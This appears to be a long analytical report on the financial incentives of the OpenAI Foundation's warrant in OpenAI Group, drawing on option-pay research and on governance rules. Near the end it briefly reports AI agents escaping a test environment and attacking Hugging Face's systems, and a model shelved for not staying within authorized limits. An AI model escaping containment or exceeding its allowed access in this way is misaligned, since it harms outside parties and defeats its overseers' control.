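A right to free shares could make even a destructive gamble attractive. For example, a company might have 100 shares at $9 each, with the Foundation owning 26 and holding a warrant for 7 free shares if the price passes $10. If the company does nothing, the Foundation ends with $234 in shares. If the company makes a bet that either takes the price just over $10 or leaves the company worthless, and the bet succeeds, the Foundation owns 33 of 107 shares in a company worth $1,000, or about $308. The Foundation therefore gains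 on average if the chance of success is above 76%. At 76%, the average price is only about $7.60, so the bet destroys nearly 16% of the company's value on average.

That is about seven times the 2.2% sacrifice calculated for the start of the term, but the gamble is also far riskier than a ten-point increase in volatility. A Foundation that valued its second $100 billion less than its first would need better odds, because losing the bet would wipe out its plain stake too.

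The company also has to be near the hurdle at the right time. If investors expect growth of 15% a year, as in the earlier illustration, the chance, measured from the recapitalization, that the share price ends between $8 and $10 is about 4% at 40% volatility and 2% at 60%. The warrant would therefore be too small to matter in most futures but would matter a great deal in a few.

### Lifting the price on the test date

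The company could also try to raise the measured price without making a large bet. It could release good news early, buy back its own shares or put off announcing an expensive safety measure until after the test. While it remains private, the company could accept worse terms from an investor in exchange for a higher headline price.

With one week left and the share price at $9.90, a further 1% rise adds about twice as much to the value of a warrant for 7 free shares as to the value of the Foundation's plain stake. At the recapitalization, the plain stake was more than four times as sensitive to the share price as the warrant was.

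Suppose the company raises its share price from $9.80 to $10.20 for one day before it falls back. The plain stake gains no lasting value unless the Foundation sells shares that day. But the Foundation would keep the free shares, which would make it about $250 billion richer after dilution, at the price on the test date. An ordinary call on 10 shares per 100 would bring it only about $7 billion, because the call's payoff starts from zero at the hurdle.

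A price gap of that size is plausible for a private company. OpenAI's late-2026 round valued the company about 11% below what it first sought. If the contract uses a single day's price or the latest funding round, a negotiation over a few percentage points could decide whether the Foundation receives free shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Averaging the price over several months would make it harder for such a small difference to decide the outcome.

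The incentive to lift the share price mostly concerns timing and presentation, so it might do little harm to the public. It becomes a safety problem if the easiest way to support the price is to release a model early or delay disclosing an accident. The other shareholders would have mixed feelings, because they benefit from a higher price but also supply the shares that the Foundation receives.

### What would remain if the warrant disappeared

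If the Foundation gave up the warrant, it would still have a strong financial reason not to restrain the company. At the end of 2025, a safety decision that cut the share price by 10% would have cost it about $14.0 billion on the shares it already owned and about $3.3 billion on the warrant, assuming 60% volatility. Cancelling the warrant would have removed only about a fifth of the total cost.

The cost of restraint has since grown with the share price. At November 2026 prices, the same 10% fall would cut the value of the plain stake alone by about $27.5 billion. The rise in the share price has therefore put more financial pressure on the Foundation than the warrant did.

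The Foundation also has almost no wealth outside OpenAI. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to the New York Times report excerpted by Slashdot. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's report on other nonprofits' worries about the Foundation's independence stressed the charity's close ties to OpenAI, and those ties would exist without the warrant.

However, only the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to accept a lower average share price for a better chance of enormous success. Replacing it with ordinary shares of equal value would remove that reason but would barely change the cost of restraint.

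The balance would shift if the Foundation sold its ordinary shares, as it may have to do to fund its grants. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the Class N stock would let the Foundation control the company's board even if it sold its entire 26% stake. Selling shares and holding other investments would reduce the Foundation's losses if restraint lowered OpenAI's share price. But if it couldn't sell the warrant, each sale would also leave it with fewer of the ordinary shares that limit its appetite for risk.

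Assuming the warrant grants its shares for free, volatility is 60%, and values are those at the end of 2025, the Foundation would accept a fall of up to 2.2% in the share price in exchange for ten more percentage points of volatility if it kept all its ordinary shares. If it sold half of them, it would accept a fall of up to 3.7%. If it sold them all, it would still appoint the company's directors, but it would accept a fall of up to 11%, the same as an investor who had only ever owned the warrant.

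## Whether holders of convex payoffs take more risk

An option that gains value from volatility can still make its owner more careful. In most of the calculations so far, the Foundation cares only about the average or market value of its holdings. A risk-averse owner also cares how widely the outcomes spread, and adding an option to an existing stake widens the spread.

### How an option can make its holder cautious

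In his 2004 article *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, the economist Stephen Ross asked when paying a person by a formula based on an asset's value makes that person more willing to gamble than owning the asset would. He found that no formula does so for everyone.

Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, describe two opposing effects in Ross's analysis. The convexity effect makes risk more appealing because an option offers gains without matching losses. But an option also makes its holder's wealth more sensitive to the share price, so through this magnification effect a holder who dislikes risk may want the price to move less.

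Economists measure dislike of risk by A(w) = −U″(w)/U′(w), where U(w) is the value a person puts on having wealth w. The larger A is, the more that person would pay to avoid a small gamble. If the person's wealth is f(x) when the share price is x, their aversion to small swings in the share price is

A(f(x)) × f′(x) − f″(x)/f′(x)

where f′ is the slope of the payoff and f″ is the rate at which the slope increases. The subtracted term is the convexity effect, which reduces aversion wherever the payoff bends upwards. The magnification effect comes from f′ in the other term, since a steeper payoff raises aversion. An ordinary call bends only at its exercise price. Above that price the payoff is steep and straight, so the convexity effect disappears for small swings.

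Suppose the Foundation holds 26 of the company's 100 shares plus an ordinary call on 10 more, and the share price is $12. Ignoring dilution, the holding is worth $332 and gains $36 for each $1 rise in the share price. Without the warrant, it would be worth $312 and gain $26. If the Foundation values money logarithmically, meaning each doubling does the same amount of good, then A(w) is 1/w. Its aversion to small swings in the share price is 36/332, or 0.108, with the warrant and 26/312, or 0.083, without it.

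Suppose the Foundation can accept a coin toss that moves the share price to either $14.50 or $10. The average, $12.25, is above the current price, so a holder who cares only about averages accepts. A Foundation with logarithmic utility also accepts if it holds only its 26 shares, because it values the toss as much as a certain price of $12.04. If it also holds the warrant, it refuses, because it values the toss as much as a certain $331.20 and already has $332.

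The warrant can encourage risk-taking at some points in its fifteen-year term and discourage it at others. While the share price is below the hurdle, the warrant makes large bets more attractive if they might lift the price above it. If the company has already succeeded and the warrant is an ordinary call, a risk-averse Foundation has more reason to protect the gain than it would with shares alone.

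### Managers who cannot hedge

Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, studied a manager who dislikes risk and whose pay includes a call option on the fund they run. The manager can change the fund's investments at any moment until a fixed date, and then receives

α × max(X − P, 0) + K

where X is the fund's final value, P is the exercise price, α is the manager's fraction of the gains, and K is the manager's cash pay and outside wealth.

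Carpenter assumes that the manager cannot hedge the option by making outside trades that cancel its risk. Her lecture notes, *Managerial Risk Incentives*, explain that a manager who could hedge would in effect sell the option at its market value, and would then want the fund to be as volatile as possible because volatility raises that value. By the same logic, a Foundation that planned to sell its warrant would prefer high volatility on the day of the sale, even if it were very cautious.

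The manager's best policy leaves the fund's final value either far above the option's exercise price or far below it. Suppose a manager has $5 in cash, receives everything the fund is worth above $10, and values money logarithmically. This manager gets no more from a final value of $9 than from zero, so it is better to give up the $9 for a chance of a much larger fund. By Carpenter's method, this manager aims for a final value of either zero or at least about $23.

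Before the final date, the volatility the manager chooses depends on how well the fund has done. It rises without limit as the fund's value falls towards zero. When the fund has done very well, the manager invests much as they would with their own money, and sometimes more cautiously. Carpenter also found that giving the manager more options reduces volatility, because each option increases the manager's exposure to the fund.

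Unlike this manager, the Foundation still loses money as the share price falls from $9 to zero, because it also owns shares outright. This changes Carpenter's result a great deal. On the last day before the test, a Foundation with logarithmic utility, 26 shares and an ordinary call on 10 would take a fair bet (one that leaves the average price unchanged) only if the price were between about $8.50 and $11.30. Even at $10, where such bets are most attractive, the best one is worth only as much to the Foundation as a 1.3% increase in its wealth.

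A warrant for free shares creates a stronger incentive to gamble. If it grants 7 shares once the price reaches $10, the same risk-averse Foundation would want to take a fair bet at any price from about $5.40 up to that hurdle. At $9, its best bet has a 78% chance of raising the price to $10 and a 22% chance of lowering it to $5.40. Taking that bet would benefit the Foundation as much as having 17% more money. Both results ignore dilution. A moderate dislike of risk therefore removes nearly all the appeal of gambling if the warrant is an ordinary call, but much less of it if the payoff jumps at the hurdle.

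The length of the term also affects how much risk a risk-averse holder takes. Carpenter's notes describe a manager who would always keep the same fraction of their own money in risky assets. The further away the payment date is, the closer the manager's initial allocation for the fund is to that fraction. The warrant should therefore have had little effect on a cautious Foundation in 2025, and could have more in the late 2030s. However, the result is a limit for very long horizons, so it does not show when the remaining term, initially fifteen years, becomes too short for it to apply.

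The manager in Carpenter's model can also change the fund's volatility in seconds by trading. The Foundation has far cruder control over OpenAI Group's volatility, because it acts through the directors it appoints and the releases it allows or stops.

### Contracts that never expire

Hedge fund managers commonly earn a fee equal to a fraction of any rise in the fund above its previous peak, or high-water mark. After a loss, they earn no such fee until the fund has recovered. The fee resembles a series of call options because each new peak sets a higher exercise price.

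Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, model a manager who has this contract with no fixed end and cares only about average earnings. The manager still keeps a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets and the rest in safe ones, as a risk-averse investor would. Panageas and Westerfield conclude that a convex payoff leads to risk-seeking only when combined with a finite horizon.

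For example, suppose a fund is at its peak of $100 and its manager earns 20% of new gains. The manager can take a safe 5% gain this year or toss a coin to gain or lose 50%. If the contract ends after the year, the safe choice earns the manager $1 and the coin toss earns $5 on average. Now suppose the contract continues, and future fees are worth 30% of the fund's value if it reaches a new peak but only $5 if it halves. Including future fees, the safe choice is worth $32.50. The coin toss is worth $30 on average, because a loss destroys most of the future fees.

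Drechsler (2011), in *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks*, added the chance that investors dismiss the manager after large losses. A manager with poor prospects elsewhere then cuts risk as the fund approaches the point of dismissal, while one with a good alternative may gamble. Data on real funds in *Tournament behavior in hedge funds* are partly consistent with this. Managers were less likely to raise risk after poor results if their fees depended on a high-water mark, if their fund was in little immediate danger of closing, or if they had a lot of their own money in it.

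OpenAI's warrant ends after fifteen years, and OpenAI has announced nothing to replace it. These are the two features that produce risk-seeking in Panageas and Westerfield's analysis. Even with a term that long, a holder who cares only about the average payoff and owns nothing except the warrant wants more volatility from the first day.

The plain stake gives the Foundation a reason to care about OpenAI Group's value after 2040. A reckless bet in 2039 would put that stake at risk, just as hedge fund managers' reckless bets risk the money they keep in their own funds. Drechsler's result is another reason to expect this restraint to weaken if the Foundation sells its shares, since it would then depend less on OpenAI's survival. OpenAI Group could also make a gamble shortly before the warrant expires less attractive by promising a new warrant at expiry, because a collapse in 2039 would make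 the new warrant worthless too.

### Is a charity risk-averse about money?

A charity's aversion to financial risk depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. If the value of spending is linear, the second $100 billion does as much good as the first, and the charity should care only about its average payoff. If the value is logarithmic, going from $100 billion to $200 billion does as much good as going from $200 billion to $400 billion.

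The difference is largest for rare, enormous payoffs. The table shows four payoffs, each averaging $10 billion, for a charity that already has $100 billion. "Worth" means the guaranteed payment that would do as much good as the payoff.

| Payoff | Worth if value is linear | Worth if value is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion for certain | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10 chance of $100 billion | $10 billion | $7.2 billion |
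| 1 in 100 chance of $1 trillion | $10 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 trillion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |

If the charity starts with W and has probability p of receiving X, the logarithmic figures come from W × (1 + X/W)^p − W.

The warrant loses even more of its value than these payoffs do, because it pays only when the Foundation is already very rich from its ordinary shares. Suppose OpenAI Group has a 10% chance of being worth $20 trillion in 2040 and otherwise ends at $500 billion. An ordinary call on 10 new shares per 100 would raise the Foundation's wealth in the good outcome from $5.2 trillion to about $6.2 trillion after dilution, an average gain of about $101 billion across both outcomes. For a charity whose good grows with the logarithm of its wealth, the call does only as much good as an extra $2.6 billion in the outcomes where OpenAI ends at $500 billion.

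On this basis, the cautious course in the earlier choice is far better than the bold one. With 13 free shares and no dilution, the cautious course brings $780 billion, while the bold course does only as much good as receiving $196 billion for certain.

The Foundation's spending probably has diminishing returns. A field such as AI safety research has a limited number of trained people, and doubling its budget would not quickly double their number. The Foundation is also too large to reason like a small donor. Someone who gives $10,000 to malaria prevention barely changes the total, so a second $10,000 does about as much good as the first. A charity with hundreds of billions of dollars could fund the best projects in many fields and then have to move on to worse ones.

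The Foundation's wealth is also concentrated in one company. *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?* (Billings et al., 2019) describes research on employees who cannot sell or easily hedge their options. The options leave them more dependent on their employer's fortunes, which makes them less willing to take risks. The Foundation could be less willing too, because it has promised $25 billion in grants and might have to break that promise if the share price collapsed.

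The best argument for linear value is that the Foundation could hand out cash. A trillion dollars is only about $125 for each person on Earth, and the last million people to receive $125 would benefit about as much as the first million. Each payment would help less than it would today if a $20 trillion OpenAI had made most people richer, and more if it had put many people out of work. Fully linear value is hard to believe for a charity of this size, but the logarithmic case may undervalue money in a world where many people urgently need it.

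### What option grants did to chief executives

In theory, convex payoffs could lead their holders to take more risk or less, so the effect has to be measured. Comparing companies that grant many options with companies that grant few doesn't isolate that effect, because boards may grant more options when they have risky projects worth backing.

Shue and Townsend avoided this problem by using the timing of option plans. Many boards set option pay in plans that last about two years. Under a fixed-value plan, the chief executive receives options of the same value each year, and that value usually rises when the next plan begins. About 90% of these plans last as long as the one before, so Shue and Townsend could predict the year of the increase from past plans alone. In the predicted years, the value of new options grew about 15 percentage points more than in other years. They then tested whether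 volatility also rose more in those years.

They ran another test on fixed-number plans, which grant the same number of options each year. The value of those grants rises and falls with the share price, which depends partly on industry-wide movements that executives don't control. The comparison group was executives on fixed-value plans, whose grants keep the same value whatever the industry does.

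The data cover chief executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, from 1992 to 2010. Across both tests, a 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. A 3.8% increase would take a company from the median volatility of 29% to about 30.1%. These estimates measure the net effect, after any magnification effect has offset some of the convexity effect.

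Most of the increase came from borrowing, which makes a company's shares more volatile even if its business doesn't change. The effect on investment was generally too small to distinguish from chance, although there were signs of a larger effect on volatility in finance and high technology. If the Foundation responded to its warrant in the same way, OpenAI might take on more debt, but its models wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous. The two risks are still somewhat connected, because a company with large fixed bills, such as OpenAI's commitments to buy computing power, has more reason to release a profitable model on time.

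The executives in the study received the options themselves, whereas the Foundation's directors receive none of the warrant. The directors should therefore feel less temptation to gamble and less fear of losing a gain, whatever other interests they may have. Nearly all the executives' options also had an exercise price equal to the share price on the day of the grant, while the warrant's hurdle began at ten times the share price. An option that far from paying out gains more from volatility, relative to its sensitivity to the share price, so a charity might respond more strongly than these executives did, if it responded to the money at all.

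### When options disappeared and when danger rose

A 2012 study by Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu found little evidence that companies adopted less risky investment and financing policies after cutting option pay. Many companies had made these cuts after a 2005 change in American accounting rules made option pay less attractive to them. If options lead executives to take more risk, the cuts should have led them to take less.

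This evidence against the theory is weaker than it first appears. Shue and Townsend point out that companies that cut options often granted more stock at the same time. Much of that stock depended on performance targets, so its payoff was also convex. The new rule also applied to every company at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013) studied a situation closer to the Foundation's, in which companies suddenly faced a greater risk of severe losses because scientists had identified chemicals in their workplaces as causes of cancer. To reduce risk, managers cut borrowing and research spending, held more cash, and bought businesses in other industries, but those with more convex pay did less of this.

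The finding suggests that a convex payoff can weaken the response to newly discovered danger. But the precautions in the study protected the companies' finances, and holding more cash helps a company survive a lawsuit without making its chemicals any safer for workers. A convex payoff might affect OpenAI's cash reserves in a similar way but affect its safety testing differently or not at all.

Security of control also affects risk-taking. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* mentions a 2009 study by Angie Low, who found that chief executives whose pay gained little from volatility reduced risk when their companies became harder to take over, which made their positions more secure. The Foundation is even more secure, because nobody can outvote it on the choice of directors, but its warrant gains value from volatility.

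Sanders and Hambrick (2007) found that chief executives with more option pay invested more heavily and produced more big gains and more big losses, with the losses outnumbering the gains. This pattern is worrying for a company whose failures could harm outsiders, but companies' own circumstances could also produce it. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman show in *Yesterday's Heroes* that a riskier financial firm may have to pay its managers more because they bear more risk through their shares. Pay and risk would then rise together even if neither pay nor options led managers to take more risk.

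### Awards with price hurdles

Much executive pay now depends on clearing a hurdle. Shue and Townsend cite research showing that by 2008 nearly 40% of share-based awards depended on performance as well as time. No study appears to have measured the effect of a hurdle as distant as the warrant's, so the closest guidance comes from theory.

Brisley (2004), in *Executive Stock Options*, considered options that managers cannot exercise for several years. If the share price rises far above the exercise price before then, the managers have a large gain to protect and may turn down risky projects that would benefit shareholders. Brisley proposes letting a growing proportion of the options become exercisable as the share price rises. The warrant, on its most likely reading, does the opposite. If OpenAI's share price passed the hurdle in 2032, a risk-averse Foundation with an ordinary call would have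 to protect that gain for eight years. Shareholders might not want the Foundation to be so cautious, but caution would suit its duty to the public.

Other models support payoffs that flatten at the top. In *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, Dittmann, Yu and Zhang (2017) derived the best contract for shareholders who want a cautious chief executive to take more risk. The contract limits the executive's losses when results are bad, becomes steeper in the middle, and gradually flattens when results are very good. Their model explained the pay of 1,707 chief executives much better than one without risk-taking incentives. Flor, Frimor and Munk (2011) found that option pay can lead to excessive risk and that a cap on pay can curb it.

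The Foundation's warrant is steepest at high share values, where these contracts flatten. That seems an odd choice for an owner whose special role is to restrain the company, since even shareholders who want to encourage risk would reward it less strongly at those values. However, the models concern hired managers, whose pay is a cost to shareholders, whereas a charity's gain in the best outcomes can be an aim in itself.

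### Tesla's awards to Elon Musk

In 2018 Tesla's board granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, options in twelve instalments, each covering 1% of the company's shares. Each instalment vested when Tesla met targets for its market value and its operations (Mondaq, *Delaware Corporate Law At An Inflection Point*). Musk had ten years to reach the market-value targets, which ran from $100 billion to $650 billion. The highest was about eleven times Tesla's value when the board announced the award.

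Musk's Tesla options are the closest public comparison to the warrant. He already owned about 21.9% of Tesla, not far below the Foundation's 26% of OpenAI Group, and the options covered about 55 new shares for every 100 he held. An ordinary call on 10 new OpenAI shares for every 100 outstanding would cover about 38 shares for every 100 the Foundation held at the recapitalization.

The payoffs have different shapes, though. Musk's exercise price was Tesla's share price in 2018, far below the later targets, so each instalment was valuable as soon as he earned it. An option with that exercise price is worth about nine tenths of a share once the share price has risen elevenfold. The award therefore resembled a right to free shares, but its value rose in twelve smaller jumps instead of a single large one.

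Tesla had met all the targets by early 2023, about five years after the grant. By December 2025 the options covered about 304 million shares and were worth about $139 billion, according to Dawn's *US court restores Elon Musk's Tesla pay package*. Exercising them all would raise Musk's stake from about 12.4% to 18.1%.

Tesla's rise in value doesn't show that the award made Musk bolder or that boldness made Tesla valuable. His existing shares already gave him a very large incentive. Ignoring later share issues, the rise to $650 billion would have made his 21.9% stake worth about $129 billion more, compared with about $71 billion from the options. The board may have designed the award around growth it already expected, and share prices rose sharply across the technology industry in those years. Nobody can observe how Tesla would have done if Musk had held the same shares and no options. A high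 share price also doesn't in itself show that the company took more risk.

Relying on Tesla's award also introduces selection bias, because the award became famous for paying so much. Companies that set similar targets and collapsed, or grew too slowly to meet them, attract less attention. A fair test would cover all such awards and measure each company's risk before and after the grant.

Musk's case shows that reaching a hurdle doesn't guarantee payment. A shareholder with nine shares sued, and in January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled the award. It held that Musk effectively controlled Tesla and that the process had been unfair to other shareholders. On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award. The justices disagreed about whether Musk had done anything wrong, so they ruled only that cancelling it was an improper remedy after he had done six years' work.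 TRT World's *Elon Musk wins appeal to reclaim $56 billion Tesla pay package* quotes their finding that he had "fully performed" under the grant.

On 6 November 2025, nine days after OpenAI's recapitalization, Tesla's shareholders approved an even larger award. It has market-value targets from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion over ten years, along with new operational targets. Dawn puts the award's possible value at $878 billion. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026) reports that Tesla valued it at $132.3 billion when granted, which is about 15% of Dawn's figure. None of it had become Musk's by the end of 2025. A separate interim award, valued at $26.06 billion, was void by October 2026.

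The new award may eventually provide more evidence about very distant hurdles, but Musk's motives differ from the Foundation's. He would own the shares personally, and Dawn reports that his main concern is greater control of Tesla. The Foundation already appoints every director of OpenAI Group, and the warrant would not increase that power.

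## Who makes the decisions and what they may weigh

The warrant can change OpenAI's conduct only by influencing the people who make its decisions, and none of them owns the warrant. If it pays out, the new shares will go to the Foundation, which can't pass the gains on to its directors. Most of those directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and some have investments of their own that may matter more to them than the Foundation's gains in 2040. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with California and Delaware also restrict what the directors may consider.

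### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation appoints the company's directors, who choose the chief executive. It can also act through its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand changes to a model or halt its release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

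The company needs the Foundation's written approval for some other decisions, such as changing its mission, selling the business or issuing more of the special shares that give the Foundation control. Budgets and purchases of computing power don't need this approval, so the Foundation has to influence them through the directors it appoints.

The other shareholders have some power over directors too. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement pointed out that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a company director, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Because the Foundation holds about 22% of the shares, holders of about 85% of the rest would have to agree, assuming one vote per ordinary share. The Foundation would then appoint the replacement. If the Foundation sold its ordinary shares, the buyers could vote them, and removing a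 director would take a smaller share of investors' votes.

### Who sits on the two boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven board members are also directors of the company: Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

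Two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve only on the Foundation's board. Kolter chairs the safety committee. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the board and the committee in September 2026. The Foundation announced that he would attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, as Kolter does.

Christiano's appointment appears to keep OpenAI's promise to have a second Foundation-only director within a year. The Delaware Department of Justice required only that two Foundation directors stay off the company's board. California's wording refers to a "current" Foundation director, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, whereas Christiano was a newcomer. But even *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the company's first year under the agreements, accepts that he met the requirement.

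The overlap between the two boards has changed little. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board at the recapitalization, and nine of eleven do now. Every shared director stayed in place because a newcomer joined the Foundation's board, so no existing director had to leave the company's.

Christiano may still have more influence than his one vote suggests. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. On joining the board, he wrote that he saw a substantial risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level (reported by the Ukrainian site InternetUA in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, 2026). Someone with these views is unlikely to care much about a payout in 2040.

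The committee consists of Foundation directors, so all its members except Kolter and Christiano must also be directors of the company. If it has more than four members, the company's directors are in the majority.

The committee also depends on the company for information. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If his colleagues share this view, the Foundation's directors leave most safety decisions to the company, so the Foundation's financial incentives can influence few of them.

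### What directors and executives gain personally

Altman is the only employee on either board, and he still has no direct stake in OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that he said at a New York Times conference in late 2026 that he should have listened to his co-founder Greg Brockman, who had urged him to take shares. His salary is about $76,000 a year, and most of his wealth comes from other investments. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) covers a Vanity Fair interview in which he said that if OpenAI's share price drops, "then it falls".

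Brockman, OpenAI's president, has far more at stake. He testified in May 2026 that his shares were worth almost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (the headline uses Singapore dollars). That is about 3.5% of the company at its March valuation, and slightly more than the $26.8 billion the Foundation's tax filing apparently gives for the whole warrant. If the share price fell by 10%, Brockman would lose about $3 billion. At the end of 2025, the same fall would have reduced the warrant's value by about as much, assuming 60% volatility.

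Brockman isn't on either board, but he helps run the company day to day. He personally keeps any gains on his shares, which gives him a strong reason to want a higher price. However, his shares don't reward volatility as the warrant does, and someone with so much of his wealth in one company might prefer that it take fewer risks. No director is known to hold anything like the warrant.

Several directors have interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* lists these:

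- Altman and D'Angelo own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, as Brockman does. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the California agreement.
- Altman's stake in Helion, a fusion company in talks to sell power to OpenAI, is worth about $1.7 billion. His stakes in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI total more than $2 billion.
- Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, which is one of OpenAI's business partners.

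Not For Private Gain adds that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Owning shares in a supplier doesn't show that a director used his position to help it. Altman left Helion's board in March because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together. California also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgment.

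These interests reward growth over the next few years. A Cerebras shareholder gains when OpenAI buys more chips, even if OpenAI's share price never rises tenfold, and a long pause in training could hurt a chip supplier well before 2040. The warrant offers directors no comparable reward. Many will probably leave before the test date, and until then nobody will know whether a cautious decision kept the Foundation from receiving the extra shares.

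If a director pushes for expansion, it will be difficult to tell whether the warrant influenced them, because they might be thinking about the Foundation's grants, their own investments or the competition.

### What the agreements say about money

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission. Under the California memorandum, the company's charter bars them from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers everything the safety committee's members do and decide in that role. Delaware's announcement of its statement of no objection uses the same phrase for the directors and applies it to safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise and its technology".

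Mowshowitz's more detailed summary of the California agreement included competitive pressure and market timing among the things the committee may not consider. Neither term appears in the memorandum, although "any other interest" is arguably broad enough to cover both.

The rule also seems to bar directors from considering the Foundation's own financial interest. It excludes the value of the Foundation's ordinary shares because the Foundation is a stockholder. The words "pecuniary interests of stockholders" might not cover the warrant, because a warrant doesn't make its holder a stockholder until the holder receives the shares, but "any other interest" does. A company director deciding whether a model is safe to release therefore shouldn't count the warrant as a reason to release it.

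A determined director could try to use the mission to justify considering the Foundation's financial gain, since the Foundation's grants are one way to pursue the mission. If a richer Foundation would cure more diseases, the director could claim that the warrant serves the mission rather than competing with it.

Accepting this argument would defeat much of the rule's purpose. The Foundation owns more than a fifth of the company, so if its gains counted as part of the mission, directors could weigh more than a fifth of shareholders' potential gains. A court would probably prefer a reading that leaves the ban intact. But neither state seems to have written the rule with the Foundation's own wealth in mind. The California memorandum doesn't mention the warrant. Delaware's attorney general said she wanted to keep the safety mission from being diluted by "the pecuniary interests of the PBC [the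 company]".

A larger gap is that the rule applies to the company's board and the safety committee, but not clearly to the Foundation's full board, which appoints the company's directors and can decide to give up its special shares. In those decisions, Foundation directors must further the mission, and they owe duties to the Foundation itself as well as to the public. Their duties to the Foundation might include protecting its assets. A Foundation director may therefore be free to consider the warrant when choosing the company's directors, even though those directors must ignore it when making safety decisions.

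### Which decisions count as safety decisions

The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues", and Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. This table gives the most natural reading of the published wording:

| Decision | Does the mission-only rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Delaying a release because its safeguards are weak | Yes |
| Pausing training after a model gets out of control | Almost certainly, since the committee oversees safety in model development |
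| Choosing a launch date for a model the committee has cleared | Unclear |
| Buying computing power or setting a revenue target | Probably not |
| Lobbying on AI laws | Probably not |
| Choosing the company's directors | Probably not |
| Stopping work to help a safer rival | Arguably yes |

The last decision is the most likely to make the Foundation lose its warrant. The agreements require the company to publish the OpenAI Charter and treat it as its principles. The Charter contains the promise to help such a rival, but Not For Private Gain notes that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation and so doesn't legally bind the company. Directors would have to ignore the money they were giving up if they treated the decision as a matter of safety, but could take the money into account if they treated it as a matter of business strategy.

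In decisions the rule doesn't cover, the directors of a public benefit corporation may balance shareholders' returns against the mission. Those business decisions can put pressure on later safety decisions. Suppose that, to grow, the company promises to pay $50 billion for computing power next year and is counting on a new model to bring in $20 billion of it, but the model turns out to need six more months of safety work. The rule bars the directors from weighing shareholders' losses when they decide whether to wait. But they might argue that releasing the model now serves the mission, because the promised payments could otherwise bankrupt OpenAI and leave it unable to pursue its mission at all.

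The rule is hard to enforce because a director can give safety reasons for a decision they made for money. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties, but the company's own compliance chief runs it with outside lawyers. The two states can question OpenAI's leaders at regular meetings and can go to court.

The rule is still useful. Nobody can openly argue in a board meeting that a model should be released because delay would endanger the warrant, and a cautious director can cite the rule when colleagues bring up the share price.

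### The pauses and the shelved release

Kolter's testimony about the committee suggests that the company accepts some restraint. Besides the two delays it formally requested, he said, the committee's requests for more information had often held up a release, and nobody had pushed back. That could mean the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

OpenAI's larger acts of restraint came after July 2026, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI paused some of the training and testing of a new model, Astra, because its hacking abilities were approaching the highest risk level in the company's safety framework. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its training while it added safeguards, citing both Astra's abilities and the July attack. It restarted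 its largest training run ten days later and began releasing Astra in early September.

Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to do safety and security work. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarizes an essay in which the company said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that around the same time OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

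It isn't publicly known who made these decisions. OpenAI has described the pauses as the company's own, and nothing published shows that the Foundation's board or the safety committee asked for them. InternetUA, drawing on a TechCrunch report, wrote that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. The committee must therefore have approved Astra's release or chosen not to stop it, and it may have helped to shelve the next version. But Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents by early September, and Not For Private Gain could not establish what role the committee played before the July attack. The pauses are thus evidence about OpenAI as a whole, and only indirectly about the Foundation.

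### Restraint while raising money

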